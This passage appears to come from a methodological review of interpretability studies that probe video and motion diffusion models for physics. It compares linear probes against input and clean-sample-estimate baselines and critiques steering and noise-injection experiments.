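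Physical plausibility is harder to detect in generated videos. Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, added noise to videos that seven generators had made and people had rated for physical common sense, then ran them through CogVideoX-2B. In their comparison of layers, the best linear probe on the model's internal states had an AUC of 0.638, about 0.10 above the same probe on the noisy input. The states also clustered strongly by generator, so a probe could score well by recognising which generator had made a video. Probes trained and tested on videos from a single generator had an average AUC of 0.611, but this fell to 0.538 when the test videos came from another generator.

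Esmati and colleagues suggest that random noise weakens the signal by taking the model off its natural path. The comparison with Tang and colleagues can't establish this, because that study used different videos and human ratings. Kneifl and colleagues obtained precise readings with random noise, which shows that some physical quantities can be read without an exact path.

### What a baseline at chance leaves open

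Kneifl et al. and Esmati et al. both say that the model constructs physical information, because probes do much better on its activations than on its input. But the activations, like the states of a VLM, cannot contain information that the input lacks, so the gap supports only the weaker claim that the model performs computation that a linear decoder cannot perform on the input.

In the noisiest condition of the study by Kneifl and colleagues, the noise has 10,000 times the power of the video. Probes on the input perform at chance, but probes on the activations of Wan and CogVideoX can still read the ball's basic motion. Either the input still contains this information in a form that the input probes can't read, or the position of the disk reveals the motion. The mirrored-disk test used much less noise, so it doesn't rule out the second explanation here.

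The input could well contain the information. Suppose two compressed videos are 200 units apart, where one unit is the standard deviation of the noise. After mixing at this noise level, they are still about 2 units apart. Comparing the noisy input with both clean videos would identify the right one about 84% of the time. A linear probe on averaged values doesn't have the clean videos to compare against and could easily fail.

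Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, tested the input baseline of Esmati and colleagues directly. That baseline averages the compressed video, which removes most of the evidence of an object vanishing or reappearing. As a simple example, let a value be 1 when an object is visible in some region and 0 when it is not:

| Sequence | Average | Sum of changes | Sum of absolute changes |
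|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 3 |

Only the last column distinguishes an object that leaves once from one that repeatedly disappears and reappears. A linear probe cannot compute absolute changes by itself.

Ghorbani compressed the 360 labelled IntPhys videos with Wan 2.1's encoder and tried to identify the physically possible video in each pair. A linear readout of the averaged values scored 52.1%, and linear readouts that kept the order of frames did little better. A linear readout of the absolute change between frames in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid scored 77.9%. Adding the grid values themselves raised the score to 79.6%, while only 5% of runs with shuffled labels scored above 56.7%.

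The information was therefore present in the input. But when the same readout was applied to each video separately, as the probes of Esmati and colleagues were, it scored only 62.1%, so the transformer probably makes plausibility much easier to read.

The inversion test with 20 steps is another reason not to treat a failed probe as proof that information is absent. Linear probes on the activations were close to chance, but the recovered noise could still regenerate a faithful video, so it must have retained most of the information.

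### Comparing activations with the model's own estimate

Esmati and colleagues also argue that video models know more physics than their output shows. Testing this claim requires a different baseline, the clean-sample estimate. If a ball falls at the right rate in that estimate, reading the same rate from the activations does not reveal hidden knowledge.

Ghorbani measured what the activations of a layer add to this estimate:

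gain = R²(estimate and layer together) − R²(estimate alone).

The models were MotionDiffuse and two versions of MDM, one with 50 denoising steps and one with 1,000. All three generate human movement from text as moving skeletons rather than video, so Ghorbani could compute the physics of each movement from its joint positions and record states along the models' own sampling paths, without inversion or added noise.

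The usual comparison suggested hidden knowledge. A fifth of the way through denoising, a linear probe on the best layer of the 50-step MDM predicted how balanced the final movement would be with an R² of 0.838, compared with 0.723 for a linear probe on the estimate and 0.783 for balance calculated directly from the estimate. But the layer's advantage disappeared when Ghorbani used more flexible readouts for both the layer and the estimate and tuned them equally carefully.

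| Quantity in the final movement | Model | Estimate alone | Layer alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | MDM, 50 steps | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| Balance | MDM, 1,000 steps | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.777 |
| Balance | MotionDiffuse | 0.823 | 0.700 | 0.823 |
| Fall rate in jumps | MDM, 50 steps | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| Fall rate in jumps | MDM, 1,000 steps | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.363 |
| Fall rate in jumps | MotionDiffuse | 0.365 | 0.326 | 0.390 |

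Adding a layer gained at most 0.01 for balance and for whether the body is off the ground. Ghorbani planted an artificial signal in the layer to check that the method could detect such a small gain. For balance, the method detected even a signal that added only 0.005.

The exception is the fall rate in jumps, for which the layer added about 0.08 to R² in both versions of MDM. By 60% of the way through denoising, the gain was below 0.02 because the estimate then contained most of the same information. In MotionDiffuse, the gain was smaller and disappeared in one of two repetitions of the analysis. The activations can therefore contain usable information before it appears in the estimate, but they did so for only one of the main quantities tested, and only during part of denoising.

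Ghorbani also found that small training sets can reverse such comparisons. Calculating balance directly from the estimate beat every trained readout with 25 training prompts, but the trained readouts did better with 200. The video studies have only a few hundred examples per task, so their comparisons may be similarly unstable.

Neither Kneifl and colleagues nor Esmati and colleagues compare activations with the clean-sample estimate. Researchers could decode the estimate into a video, track the ball, fit its gravity, and then test whether adding the activations improves the prediction. Ghorbani proposes a similar experiment. Such a test would show whether the activations contain information about gravity that the decoded video lacks. Finding out what the network makes easier to read would still require a comparison with the input.

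### Steering a rolling ball

Kneifl and colleagues tested whether one of their decoded quantities affects the output. They took seeds for which each model normally generated a ball rolling left and pushed the states towards the probe's direction for "right", rotating each token's state about a quarter of the way towards the probe's weights for that token. They did this at one layer during the first 10 of 40 denoising steps. A separate tracking program measured which way the ball rolled, so the result did not depend on the probe.

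| Result | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls right after a push to the right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Rolls right when the prompt asks for it | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Rolls right after a push to the left | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Still rolls left after a push to the left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

This is evidence that the edited states can control the ball's direction. The paper reports 52 seeds, but 45%, 30% and 1.7% do not correspond to whole numbers out of 52. All three would fit a sample of 60.

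The last row shows that the push often disrupts the video. Between 23% and 67% of the balls that had rolled left no longer moved clearly left after a push to the left. Because that push favours the motion the balls already had, the result is a poor measure of how often disruption alone would make a ball roll right. Random pushes of the same size would measure that.

It is also unclear whether the push changes a general representation of direction. The probe has separate weights for every token, about 168 million weights in total for Wan. Ridge regression makes these weights a combination of the training examples, so the push may act like a blurred template of balls rolling right, including the ball's position in each frame. When Kneifl and colleagues used the same vector for every token, which cannot specify locations, the video deteriorated before the ball changed direction.

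The study had no working steering method for the other quantities, including speed, momentum and gravity. Its accurate probes used averaged states, which do not work for steering, and probes with separate weights for each token failed with so few videos. The strongest decoding results therefore come without evidence that the output depends on the decoded information.

### Decodability and influence across depth

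Esmati and colleagues looked for the layers that influence plausibility. They generated videos from the recovered noise of 180 possible scenes, then generated them again while adding noise to the output of one transformer block, repeating this for each block. For a state h, the altered state was

h + 0.5 · s · ε,

where s is the standard deviation of the values in each token's state and ε is random noise. They then inverted each new video and used their plausibility probe to measure how much less plausible it had become.

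Noise had the strongest effect in different blocks from those where plausibility was easiest to decode. In the smallest Wan model, decoding was best around block 22 of 30, but noise had the most effect around blocks 3 to 5. The first few blocks also mattered most in CogVideoX-2B, where decoding peaked at block 21. In LTX-2B, both early and late blocks had large effects, while decoding peaked at block 17 of 28.

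Esmati and colleagues suggest that the models establish physical structure early and that it becomes easiest to read in the middle layers. The results would also fit a less specific explanation, that noise in an early block can damage shapes, textures and motion together because it passes through nearly all the remaining layers. Measuring the damage to properties unrelated to physics, such as an object's colour, would help distinguish between these explanations.

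### Outcomes scored by a probe

Another weakness of the test by Esmati and colleagues is that it uses a probe to score how plausible each altered video is. They trained the probe on benchmark videos, not on videos damaged by internal noise, so its scores may reflect visual artefacts rather than violations of physics. They acknowledge that their measure may inherit the probe's biases. Human ratings or object tracking would give a more independent result.

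The problem is clearest when an experimenter uses the same probe to choose an intervention and to score it. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a probe on layer 5 of the video encoder VideoMAE to predict whether a video was impossible. Alam then added the probe's own direction to the states, with strength α, and applied the probe again. If w is the probe's weight vector and b its offset, the new score at layer 5 is

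w · (h + αw/‖w‖) + b = w · h + b + α‖w‖.

The score must rise when α is positive and fall when α is negative, whether or not the model uses this direction. The probe classified every test video as impossible at α = 5 and as possible at α = −5.

Alam also added the direction at other layers. At layers 0 to 4, it changed the same share of classifications as at layer 5, and the residual stream would carry an early addition forward to the probe. At layers 6 to 11, it changed none, because the probe reads layer 5, which the model has already computed by then. Alam nevertheless takes this as evidence that the physical representation is located at layer 5 and earlier. VideoMAE generated no video in this experiment, and Alam measured no later output.

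Tang and colleagues avoided this circularity by scoring their interventions with outside benchmarks. They used a small nonlinear probe to discard unpromising videos partway through generation. On CogVideoX-2B, discarding videos with the probe scored 0.515 on PhyGenBench, a test of physical plausibility, which was 0.025 higher than discarding them at random (0.490). Their table also lists 0.370 for the ordinary model, a figure from the benchmark's creators. The difference between 0.370 and 0.490 probably comes from the setup or from chance, because keeping a video at random should score the same on average as generating just one.

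Tang and colleagues also changed the states during generation in the direction that raised the probe's score. On CogVideoX-5B, this raised the benchmark score from 0.365 with selection alone to 0.496. On Wan 2.1-14B, the score fell from 0.612 to 0.606.
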